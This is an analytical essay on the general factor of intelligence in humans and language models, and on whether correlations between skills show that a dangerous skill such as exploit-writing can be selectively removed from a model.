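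Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck. People with weak ones lose marks on verbal, spatial and numerical tests, whatever their other strengths, so scores on these tests correlate. In some descriptions, including *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, even another executive process cannot compensate for a weak one.

The theory's main attraction is that it explains why working memory and abstract reasoning correlate so strongly with g: tests of both rely heavily on executive processes. It also easily accounts for broad abilities, since verbal tests, for example, share verbal processes as well as executive ones. Kovacs and Conway argue in *What Is IQ?* that, on this view, an IQ score is an index of several abilities rather than a measure of a general one.

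This account differs from Spearman's if the executive processes are many and largely independent, because then there is no general ability. If they are all aspects of one capacity for controlling attention, that capacity would look a lot like g. Researchers haven't settled which is right, and Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not yet specify the executive processes. When they compared a simulation of the theory with three existing data sets, the results didn't match a leading model of executive functions. They blame this largely on methodological problems in the earlier studies.

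### Is the general factor an artefact?

Some critics argue that g needs no explanation because the mathematics guarantees it. If every test correlates positively with every other, the first principal component must have positive loadings on all of them. Shalizi makes this argument in *g, a Statistical Myth*, and the psychometrician Peter Schönemann made it earlier.

If all the tests correlate positively, their weights on the first component must all have the same sign. The first component maximises a variance that includes a term for each pair of tests, equal to the product of their two weights and their correlation. This term is negative when the two weights have opposite signs. Changing all the negative weights to positive ones would make every such term positive and leave the rest unchanged, which would increase the variance, so weights with mixed signs can't give the maximum.

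Even a large first factor is easy to get. Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and the first factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. When the correlations were all below 0.5, it still accounted for 29%.

The general factor is an artefact in the sense that the algebra produces one from any table of positive correlations, but the algebra doesn't explain why the correlations are positive. If Spearman had found that boys who were good at Classics were bad at mathematics, there would have been no general factor. The algebra also doesn't guarantee that one factor will reproduce all the correlations in a table. Spearman's original theory predicted that one factor would, and the prediction was wrong.

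Shalizi answers the first point by noting that psychologists tend to accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with existing ones, so the positive correlations may partly reflect how they choose tests. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, an essay written in reply, argues that if Shalizi is right, a psychologist who ignored g and tried to measure several independent abilities should get many zero or negative correlations. Louis Thurstone came close to trying this in the 1930s, when he proposed seven separate primary abilities, but he later had to allow his factors to correlate. Choosing tests this way may therefore strengthen the positive correlations, but it is unlikely to be their whole cause.

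### What the evidence for a real g rules out

The most striking other evidence for a real general ability comes from comparing different test batteries. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared three batteries taken by the same people and found that the general factors were nearly identical. We would have no reason to expect the general factors from two of Shalizi's random tables to match in this way. The finding is strong evidence that g is not an accident of whichever tests a psychologist happens to pick.

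It doesn't favour Spearman over Thomson, however. In the sampling example above, the total scores of two ten-test batteries with no test in common correlate at 0.95, and the underlying factors correlate perfectly because both track the same total. Mutualism with equal links has the same consequence, because any large group of abilities reflects the sum of the resources. Both accounts predict nearly identical factors as long as the batteries are broad.

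Defenders of a single general ability also cite g's correlation with life outcomes, which Conway and colleagues list as academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity. These correlations show that test scores measure something that matters outside the test room, but all four accounts predict them. In Thomson's account, for example, jobs draw on the same elements as tests. Shalizi adds that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, and nobody would take that score for a single cause. Test scores are also fairly stable over a lifetime. An article in The Psychologist reports that about half of the variance is stable from age 11 to about 80, which could mean that one ability is stable or that many are.

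Genetic correlations don't by themselves show that there is a single general ability, even though genes are causes. Two abilities have a positive genetic correlation if the same genetic differences affect both. A single inherited ability would produce such correlations among all abilities, but so would overlapping samples. Suppose each of Thomson's elements has its own genes, which account for half of its variance. Two tests that share 64% of their elements then also share 64% of their genes, and their genetic correlation is 0.64. Mutualism would produce positive genetic correlations too, because genes that improve memory indirectly improve everything that memory helps.

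Tests with higher loadings on g tend to be more heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for more of the variance in their scores. To reproduce this pattern with the mutualism model, van der Maas and colleagues had to assume that the genetic influences on different resources are slightly correlated, at between 0.01 and 0.09. This assumption brings back a little of the common cause that the model was meant to avoid.

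Other evidence would separate the accounts more clearly. A biological measure that correlated perfectly with g would support Spearman, and van der Maas and colleagues say it would be the best way to refute their own model. So far nobody has found one. Purer tests could decide between Thomson and mutualism. If tests correlate only because they share elements, as Thomson proposed, the correlation should vanish once each test measures a single element, but it should remain if abilities help each other grow. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that tests this pure seem impossible to build.

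### One table, several causes

Imagine ten tests that all correlate with one another at exactly 0.64. Three of the accounts can produce this table, down to the last decimal place:

| Account | What would give ten tests a correlation of 0.64 | What a high score on the general factor means |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | Every test has a loading of 0.8 on one ability | More of that ability |
| Thomson | Every test uses 64% of the elements, and every pair of tests has 41% of them in common | A higher total over all the elements |
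| Mutualism | Each of ten abilities helps the other nine, with every Mᵢⱼ equal to 1/12 | A higher total of separate resources |

In the mutualism model, each ability at equilibrium is proportional to Kᵢ + T/3, where T is now the sum of ten independent resources. If each resource has a variance of 1, this quantity has a variance of 25/9 and a covariance of 16/9 between any two abilities, so their correlation is 16/25, or 0.64. Process overlap theory can produce a similar table if all ten tests depend equally on executive processes, because every pair of tests would then have the same correlation.

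Real tables are less regular, and the match isn't always perfect. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that some versions of mutualism, such as one where the abilities help each other in a circle, are not equivalent to any factor model. But each account also has versions that allow for broad abilities and unequal loadings. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary fitted Thomson's model to test scores and concluded that it was statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two describe the brain in very different ways.

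Shalizi suggests in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that the full set of scores might help distinguish a single factor from Thomson's many elements, because it might contain information that the correlations leave out. With one factor and ten tests, people's expected scores all lie on a line in ten-dimensional space, but Thomson's model doesn't require this. Random noise blurs the difference, and Shalizi offers this only as an idea for a statistical test.

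The dispute continues. In *More than "just 1 g"?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) argue that there are two general factors, one that causes test performance and one that merely summarises it. The accounts also differ on what would happen to the other abilities if someone lost one of them, but a correlation matrix doesn't record such a loss. It can show that a single general ability is possible, but we would expect the same matrix if there were only many small abilities with overlapping uses, or separate abilities that had developed together.

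## What makes language models' abilities rise together?

Scale is the best-supported reason that language models' abilities rise together. Models with more parameters (weights), more training data and more computing power tend to be better at almost everything. But scale doesn't explain how a larger model gets better at chemistry, programming and legal questions at the same time. Researchers have suggested that tasks share many small learned parts, that practice at one task improves others, and that developers pay to improve every skill. Several of these explanations can be true together, and they are easier to test than theories of human intelligence because a developer can train a model twice and change only one thing.

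### Scale

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers call the average error in these predictions the loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to it, which Arora and Goyal (2023) use as a starting point in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

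Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The constant 1.61 is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.50, of which 0.89 is avoidable. With ten times as many of both, the loss is 2.05, of which 0.44 is avoidable. Since the training text covers nearly every subject, halving the avoidable loss usually means fewer mistakes in many fields.

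Comparing models within a family is close to an experiment on scale, because the models differ mainly in size. Ruan and colleagues looked at 21 families and found that, within each one, the general factor rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (the number of calculations used in training). R², the share of the variance in the general factor that this line predicts, was above 0.9, although many families have only three to five sizes, which makes a good fit easier to get. Still, the abilities rose together when developers changed little except scale. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, so scale alone doesn't determine how a model compares with those of other developers.

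Model size is less closely tied to ability when we compare models from many developers. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it dropped to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted. The first component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Size explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. This probably understates the effect of scale, because two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text.

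Kearns's structured capabilities model, which puts size before capabilities and capabilities before scores, has two equations. In simplified form, they are

capability = w × log(size) + a part specific to the model

score = the sum of (loading × capability) + error

Kearns rescaled the scores before fitting the model because they level off near chance at the bottom and near 100% at the top. In an ordinary factor analysis of the original scores, one dominant factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and a feel for meaning, and the third as keeping track of many steps.

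Kearns's own comparison weakens the case for treating the general factor as a stand-in for size. Rescaling the scores without including size in the statistical model gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so rescaling was the main reason the dominant factor broke up. All three factors also rise with size, so they still share an influence. The structured model's advantage in predicting unseen tasks was not statistically significant, and Kearns makes no causal claim. The thesis shows that size and the general factor are closely related, but Ruan and colleagues' model families are better evidence that scale is a cause.

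### Shared small parts

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, such as carrying a digit in addition. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first.

Suppose the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number. A model that has learned the first n quanta still makes mistakes wherever it needs a later one. Adding up the shares of text that need later quanta gives an avoidable loss proportional to n^−α. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and the loss falls smoothly as models get larger, as it does in practice. Michaud and colleagues checked this on an artificial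 problem with 500 subtasks. Their networks learned each subtask abruptly, but at different points, so the average loss fell smoothly.

On this account, a general factor can appear even if no two tests share any quanta. Suppose one test has three questions that need quanta number 10, 1,000 and 100,000, and another has three that need numbers 20, 2,000 and 200,000. A model that has learned the first 500 quanta gets one question right on each test, and a model that has learned the first 5,000 gets two right on each. The scores rise together because all the models learn the quanta in the same order. In Thomson's account of human intelligence, by contrast, tests correlate because they use some of the same elements.

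Real language seems to involve overlap as well. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that each prediction uses several quanta. They describe their evidence from language models as tentative.

Arora and Goyal base their theory on overlap. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list. Because of the random draw, a model's remaining mistakes can't be confined to a few skills, so a lower loss means improvement in nearly all of them. They also prove that ability at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as ability at single skills. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion possible combinations of four, far more than any training set could contain, so a model that is good at many of them must be able to combine skills in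 new ways. The theory's weak point is the assumption of a random draw, which is close to Thomson's. The skills needed for real texts aren't random. A recipe rarely requires calculus, for example, and some skills could overlap with the rest much less than the theory assumes.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses quanta to explain why a larger model gains less when new text is limited.

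In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models learn skills in a common order. They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks throughout training. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then capitalizing it all. The orders in which two models learned the tasks had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, even though one was trained mostly on ordinary language and the other on a mixture with much more code. These results support the idea of a common order. However, the agreement was much weaker when the researchers judged when a task was learned by a model's progress towards its own best score instead of by a fixed level of accuracy.

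Liu and colleagues also found that models learned the combined task after both of its parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases they learned it before one of its parts, and in three they learned it before both. So models often build on simpler skills, but they can also learn a combination directly.

A network's training data may affect which of these it does. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained small networks on logic problems in which one computation was a building block for another. When the two kinds of problem were about equally common, the networks learned the building block first. When the combined problem was five times as common, they mostly learned it without learning the building block first. If large language models behave in the same way, two skills could share parts in one model but not in another. But these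 networks were tiny, and even Liu and colleagues' tasks are very unlike finding a flaw in software. Shared parts could plausibly explain how scale improves so many abilities, but nobody has yet measured how much the skills that matter here overlap.

### Transfer from one task to another

Transfer means that training on one kind of task changes performance on another. If transfer is positive and widespread, abilities will rise together, much as in mutualism, where each ability helps others grow. Researchers usually study transfer by training an existing model further on one subject. They may use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely, or supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate written solutions.

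In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that did well at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not transfer to other fields. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics and found that the effect on other skills depended on the training method. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a programming test from 29.7% to 40.6% and left its instruction-following score about the same, at 70%. Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions produced nearly as large a gain in mathematics, but the programming score fell to 21.9% and the instruction-following score to 42.3%.

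Whether training on one skill improves others also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training helped with programming but not with everything else.

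Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four subjects in *When Domains Interact*. They trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time and tested it on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
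| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

All the effects were positive, but they were not symmetrical. Practice on logic problems improved mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics problems did, while mathematics practice did little for logic. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training, so almost any practice could bring out what it had learned.

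Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. After training on mathematics, the model's science score rose from 10.7% to 19.6%, but random guessing on the four-option multiple-choice test would score about 25%. A model that scores below that is probably failing to finish its answers or to put them in the expected form. Learning to do so would raise its scores in every subject.

Training on a second subject could also make the model worse at the first. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on science and then on mathematics, its science score was 12.9 points lower than after training on science alone.

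Cheng and colleagues attribute such mixed results to a change in which strategies a model chooses. Reinforcement learning on mathematics favours the strategies that solve mathematics problems. Performance on another task improves if the same strategies work there, and falls if the task needs a strategy that the training has made rarer. Consistent with this, Qwen used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question after training, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers took an approach that the original model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question, though the original might have used it with more attempts.

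Two other studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that models already have. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared how training on each of six subjects changed a model's weights, using a measure that is 1 when two changes point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Nearly all pairs scored between −0.15 and 0.15. Mathematics and programming had the most negative score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice in either subject strengthens a single reasoning ability.

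Transfer looks stronger within a field. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese programming model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on all six outside programming benchmarks. The largest gain was on software projects that take hours, much longer than any task in its training. It completed five of 20 such projects, up from one.

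These studies show that transfer happens, but not that it produces much of the general factor. They cover short periods of extra training, whereas models acquire most of their knowledge earlier, from general text. If learning one subject improves ability in others during that earlier stage, experiments like these would mostly miss it.

### Paying for every skill

Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers can afford to build them.

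AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned from fairly unselected web text and beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

According to the essay, the "Claudiness" component is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic programming did not make its models equally good at advanced mathematics. The essay presents developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries as stronger evidence, since this spending would be less necessary if general training were enough. But the spending isn't conclusive either, because a company might buy accounting tasks to improve a model's accounting and find that they improve many other abilities too.

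The transfer experiments fit neither extreme. In Yang and colleagues' study, training on logic problems raised the model's logic score by 77 points, while training on any other subject raised it by at most 13, so that skill had to be trained separately. But training on the 1,700 programming tasks improved results on six different benchmarks. Developers rarely publish what they train on, so it is difficult to say how much of the general factor comes from training skills separately. Skills that developers did not try to improve would be more informative, and offensive cyber skills in some recent models may be an example.

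### Krakauer's test of a mechanism

Krakauer asks whether the factor is mechanistic or only statistical. It would be closer to a mechanism if it came from something inside the models, such as their common architecture or the task of predicting text, and closer to a statistical summary if it came from overlapping training data or from later models being better at everything.

Krakauer removes the general factor from benchmark scores separately for models from two periods, then checks whether the same benchmarks still group together. Stable groups would suggest a real division in how models work rather than an accident of which models were available. Among four benchmarks, the correlation between residuals kept the same sign in both periods for four of the six pairs. Krakauer concludes that the broad division between reasoning and carrying out procedures seems to come from how models work,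 while the finer groupings depend on which models are tested.

Even this mixed result overstates the support for the mechanistic explanation. All four stable pairs were negatively correlated, but subtracting the general factor tends to make the remaining correlations negative regardless of the models, with an average of about −0.33 for four tests. The two periods also include only eight and seven models.

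A deeper problem with the test is that it examines what remains after the general factor is removed. Mathematics and science could form a stable group whether the factor came from one ability, a common list of quanta or the budgets of large companies. The factor stays strong among models from the same few months, but that doesn't identify its source either, because those models still differ in size, data and cost.

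Model size, amount of training text and specialised training tend to increase together, because a company with a large budget can afford more of all three. In a table of benchmark scores, each will therefore appear to explain much the same variance. Experiments can partly separate them. Within a model family, scale raises many abilities even though the training recipe stays the same, and at a fixed size, practice in one subject can raise or lower scores in others. To measure how much each contributes to the general factor, researchers would need many models in which the three varied independently, and public leaderboards don't include such a set.

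## Can correlations between models predict what happens when one model is changed?

Correlations between models can't by themselves predict what happens when one model is changed. They describe how models differ from one another, whereas selective removal changes a single model, and the effect of that change can even be the opposite of what the correlation suggests. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give typing as an example. People who type faster tend to make fewer errors, because good typists are both quick and accurate, but a typist who is forced to speed up makes more errors.

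The argument that selective removal must leak takes a similar step, from differences between models to the effect of altering one of them.

### What a factor says about one individual

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that a factor model can't support the claim that Einstein did well on a test because of his general intelligence, or g. They accept that a real difference in g between two groups of people could cause a difference in their average scores. But in the model, g is constant within one person, so it can't explain that person's score, because a cause has to vary along with its effect.

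Borsboom and colleagues think the claim that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent is really a comparison between people, because our only evidence for it is that other people, who have less g, score lower. We can use it to explain why Einstein outscored John, who is less intelligent, but not to explain how Einstein's mind produced the answers or to predict what would happen if part of it changed.

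For height, making a person taller has the same effect as replacing them with a taller person. Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelves as someone who is naturally that tall. Borsboom and colleagues say that nobody has shown this equivalence for intelligence.

They also describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence isn't one of the steps. If g were shorthand for how well the steps go, it would stand for different things in different people. For example, John and Peter may be equally intelligent and fail the same puzzle, John because he can't remember the pattern and Peter because he can't picture a rotation.

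A group can have a simpler factor structure than its members. Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated people who each had a different factor structure, so that one person's scores varied along one dimension over time and another's along two. When the researchers compared these people at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted extremely well, although most of the individuals had some other structure. One strong factor across 156 language models therefore doesn't show that any of them has a single general ability.

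*On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) gives two conditions that normally distributed scores must meet for results from a group to apply to its members. Each individual's scores must be stable over time, with no trend, and every individual must follow exactly the same model, with the same number of factors and the same loadings. Learning changes scores over time, so Molenaar expects most psychological processes to fail the first condition. Language models fail both, since training changes their abilities and developers use different data and designs.

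Meeting both conditions still wouldn't be enough to predict the effect of deleting a skill, because the conditions concern how an individual varies without intervention. A complete record of one model's scores during training could show that two skills always rose together, but not what happens to one when a developer deletes the other.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a factor can't be a cause unless it acts within individuals. In a reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind factor models. If Weinberger is right, the case against selective removal needs more evidence, because even to call the general factor a cause, we would have to show that it acts inside each model.

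AI developers can collect evidence of how changing a model affects its abilities by copying the model, altering one copy and giving both the same tests. Psychologists can't run this experiment on people.

### Deleting one skill in four worlds

Suppose a model has ten skills, each at a level of 100, where 0 means complete inability. A developer wants to remove one dangerous skill, D, and keep the other nine, and has perfect tools that change only what they are aimed at. The result still depends on why the ten skills correlate across models.

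In the first hypothetical world, which the argument for unavoidable leaks assumes, one shared ability contributes 60 points to every skill, and knowledge specific to each skill contributes the other 40. Deleting D's specific knowledge leaves D at 60. To lower D to 30, the developer must also halve the shared ability, which lowers every other skill from 100 to 70.

However, we can't infer the 60 points from the correlations. Suppose the shared contribution has a standard deviation of 8 points across models and each specific contribution has one of 6. Each skill then has a variance of 64 + 36 = 100, and any two skills correlate at 64/100, or 0.64, whether the shared ability contributes 60 points on average or only 20. But if it contributes only 20, deleting D's specific knowledge would leave D at 20 instead of 60. The effect of removal depends on how much of the skill itself comes from the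 shared ability, while a loading measures how much of the difference between models comes from it.

In a world of shared parts, there is no general ability. Each skill uses a random 64% of a large number of small parts, as in Thomson's theory, and the correlations are again 0.64. The developer can safely delete only those parts of D that no retained skill uses. A given retained skill leaves any particular part unused with a probability of 0.36, so the deletable share of D is

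0.36 = 36% with one retained skill

0.36² = 13% with two

0.36³ = 4.7% with three

The chance that none of the nine retained skills uses a given part of D is 0.36⁹, or about 0.01%. If there are 1,000 parts, D uses 640 of them, and on average fewer than one of those is used by D alone. The developer could instead delete every part D uses, which would bring D to zero, but each of the other skills would lose 64% of its parts.

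This result depends heavily on the assumption that a skill declines in proportion to the parts it loses, so that losing 5% of its parts removes 5% of the skill. If D needed every one of its parts, deleting a single part that no other skill used would destroy D without harming the others. With three retained skills and 1,000 parts, the developer would have about 30 such parts to choose from. So heavy overlap alone doesn't make a skill hard to delete.

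The third possibility is mutual help, in which each ability helps the others grow. Let each of the ten abilities have resources K = 1, and let M, the strength of the help between any two, be 0.05. All ten end up at the same level x, where

x = 1 + 9 × 0.05x, so x = 1/0.55 = 1.82

Now the developer cuts D's own resources to almost nothing before the abilities grow. D then gets only the help of the other nine, and they get almost their usual help. If y is the level of each of the nine,

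D = 9 × 0.05y = 0.45y

y = 1 + 8 × 0.05y + 0.05D = 1 + 0.4225y

This gives y = 1.73 and D = 0.78. D ends at 43% of its former level, and the others lose about 5%. With help this weak, the abilities correlate at only 0.21. Getting correlations of 0.64, as in the other worlds, requires M = 1/12. D then ends at 69% of its former level, and the others lose 8%.

If the developer waits until growth has finished before wiping out D, the other abilities lose nothing, because they have already benefited from it. D stays suppressed until someone trains the model further. Any remaining trace of D will then grow back to 43%, even if D still has almost no resources of its own. Only an ability at exactly zero never recovers, because growth in the mutualism equation is proportional to the current level.

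Finally, the skills may be entirely separate and correlate only because developers with large budgets spend more on every skill. If the budget contributes a standard deviation of 8 points to each skill and everything else contributes 6, the correlations are again 0.64. In this case, the developer can delete D completely, and the other nine skills stay at 100.

| Why the skills correlate | Remaining skill | Collateral loss | Restoration |
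|---|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | 60% of D, if the shared ability contributes 60 points | None at first; lowering D to 30% costs every other skill 30% | D's specific knowledge has to be learned again |
| Shared parts | 95% of D with three retained skills, almost all of it with nine | None; deleting all of D's parts instead costs every other skill 64% | Most of D's parts are still there, so little has to be relearned |
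| Mutual help (M = 0.05) | 43% of D | About 5% | If the developer deletes D after training, more training can bring it back to 43% or higher |
| Separate skills, one budget | None | None | Someone has to pay to train D again from the start |

Real models are messier than any of these. Parts differ in importance, developers' tools are imperfect, and a model has many more than nine skills worth keeping. The overlap also depends on which skills are compared, since writing exploits must have more in common with fixing software than with writing poetry. One model may also mix several of these worlds, with some skills nearly separate and others sharing almost everything. None of this makes the correlation matrix more informative about removal. If all ten skills correlate with one another at 0.64, a careful deletion can leave anywhere from none to almost all of D.

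### What brain injuries did to human abilities

In people, the general factor g is as well established as any, yet strokes and other brain injuries sometimes come close to removing a single ability. A positive manifold, meaning positive correlations among scores on different cognitive tests, therefore doesn't prevent selective loss, although some injuries do lower performance broadly.

*Lesion Mapping of Cognitive Abilities Linked to Intelligence* (2009) compared where 241 patients had localised brain damage with how they scored on a standard intelligence test. Low scores for verbal comprehension went with damage to the left inferior frontal cortex, while problems with working memory and with organising what one sees went with damage elsewhere. All these abilities correlate in healthy people, and the test combines them into a single IQ.

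A year later, Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues looked for damage that lowers g itself (*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, 2010). They also studied 241 patients, and calculated g with a factor analysis of several cognitive tests. Low g was associated with damage to a limited network in the frontal and parietal lobes. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, pointed out in a Caltech news release that general intelligence could have turned out not to depend on specific brain areas at all.

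*The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest example of selective loss. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and tests of it usually load highly on g. The researchers used scans of healthy people to map two brain systems, one that becomes active during many kinds of difficult task and one that responds to language. They then measured how much of each system was damaged in 80 patients.

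| | Damage to the system for difficult tasks | Damage to the language system |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid intelligence | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Verbal fluency, after removing what fluid intelligence predicts | 0.17 | −0.28 |

The figures are correlations, so a negative number means patients with more damage did worse. Damage to the system for difficult tasks predicted a loss of fluid intelligence but not of verbal fluency, which is how many words starting with a given letter someone can produce in a minute. Damage to the language system predicted the reverse. Yet across the same patients, fluid intelligence and verbal fluency had a correlation of 0.41. From that correlation alone, someone could easily have concluded that one can't be damaged without the other.

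These effects are small. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for 9% of the differences between patients. The researchers also had to estimate each patient's fluid intelligence before the injury from age and a reading test. They left out patients with obvious language disorders, who might have shown a larger effect of language damage.

*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises earlier work on patients with frontal brain damage, dementia or Parkinson's disease. These patients did worse than healthy people on several tests, including one where they sorted cards by a changing rule, but the gap disappeared after researchers accounted for fluid intelligence. A gap remained on tests that required handling several tasks at once. So brain damage or disease can lower a skill by lowering a more general ability, or it can affect the skill more directly,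 and researchers had to test each skill separately to find out which.

General ability can also hide how selective an injury is. In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) studied 473 patients and mapped which brain damage lowered language, memory, processing speed and visuospatial ability. The maps overlapped less after the researchers separated g from the scores for each ability, and in many cases an ability's distinct location became visible only then.

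I don't think the fact that brain damage can lower g shows that there is a single general ability, partly because researchers disagree about where the damage has to be. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, point mainly to the right frontal lobe, while Sozer and colleagues connect g with the left side, around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. *Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability*, which covers 402 patients, finds the most critical site in the same general area, where several bundles of nerve fibres meet. An injury there could disconnect many separate abilities at once, which would lower g even if there were no general ability.

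According to *Binet's Error* (2017), frontal damage often leaves a patient's IQ unchanged, because IQ tests also measure accumulated knowledge. Whether an injury looks general or selective therefore depends partly on which tests the patient takes.

This evidence may not carry over to language models, because a brain and an artificial neural network may organise skills very differently. Language and problem-solving are also broad faculties, whereas a developer may need to separate exploit-writing from software repair, which probably share much more. The injuries show that one ability can be lost without another even when the two share a strong common factor, but they don't show whether this is possible for two closely related skills.

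### What practice and schooling improved

Training allows the opposite experiment, because it adds ability instead of removing it. If tests correlate because of one shared ability, and practice strengthens that ability, scores should rise most on the tests with the highest loadings.

*Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) combined 64 studies in which a total of 26,990 people took the same intelligence tests twice. People usually score higher the second time. After correction for statistical artefacts, the correlation between a test's loading on g and the size of the gain was −1.00, so scores improved least on the tests most closely related to g. The paper concluded that practice doesn't raise g. This may be too strong, since a small rise in g could be hidden if people also learned more test-specific tricks on the tests with low loadings. But the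 gains didn't follow the pattern that a rise in g alone would produce.

Years of schooling train people more than taking a test twice does. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) followed 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten different cognitive tests at about 70. People with more education did better at 70 than their scores at 11 predicted. Statistical models in which education improved particular skills directly fitted the data better than models in which it raised g, and through it performance on all the tests.

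This study didn't assign people to different amounts of schooling, so other differences between them, such as their later jobs, could explain part of the result. Still, both studies suggest that people can improve at particular tests without a matching rise in g, even though scores on the tests correlate across people. Neither shows that those skills could be removed without affecting others, because removing a skill may not be the reverse of learning it.

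### What the correlations can tell a developer

Correlations between models can predict how strong a dangerous skill will be in an unaltered model. In the earlier example, an exploit-writing test had a loading of 0.9, so a model two standard deviations above average on the general factor had a predicted score of 1.8 standard deviations above average. If the residuals are normally distributed, about 95% of such models will score between 0.9 and 2.7. That range is wide, but a developer could still expect a better than average skill before running any dangerous tests. The prediction requires a known loading and a new model of the same general kind as those used to estimate the loading, so it does not cover a model from which someone has just removed the skill.

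Correlations can also change how likely we think a clean removal is before anyone tries it. Borsboom and Haslbeck argue that we can't infer what happens inside one person from patterns across people, but we can rule out theories that fail to predict those patterns. They point out that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing different people.

Here is how that might work for selective removal, with invented numbers. Someone who has never seen a benchmark table might give equal probability to the four worlds above and a fifth in which skills are separate and budgets have no effect, so scores don't correlate. Removal is clean in two of the five, so the probability of a leak is 60%. The positive manifold then rules out the fifth world. The other four predict the correlations equally well, so they remain equally likely, and the probability of a leak rises to 75%.

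Suppose a developer deletes a serious skill with no measurable damage to the rest, and that this would happen 80% of the time if skills were separate but 5% of the time in each of the leaky worlds. The probability that we live in one of the leaky worlds then drops from 75% to 16%, which makes a single good experiment stronger evidence than the whole table of correlations.

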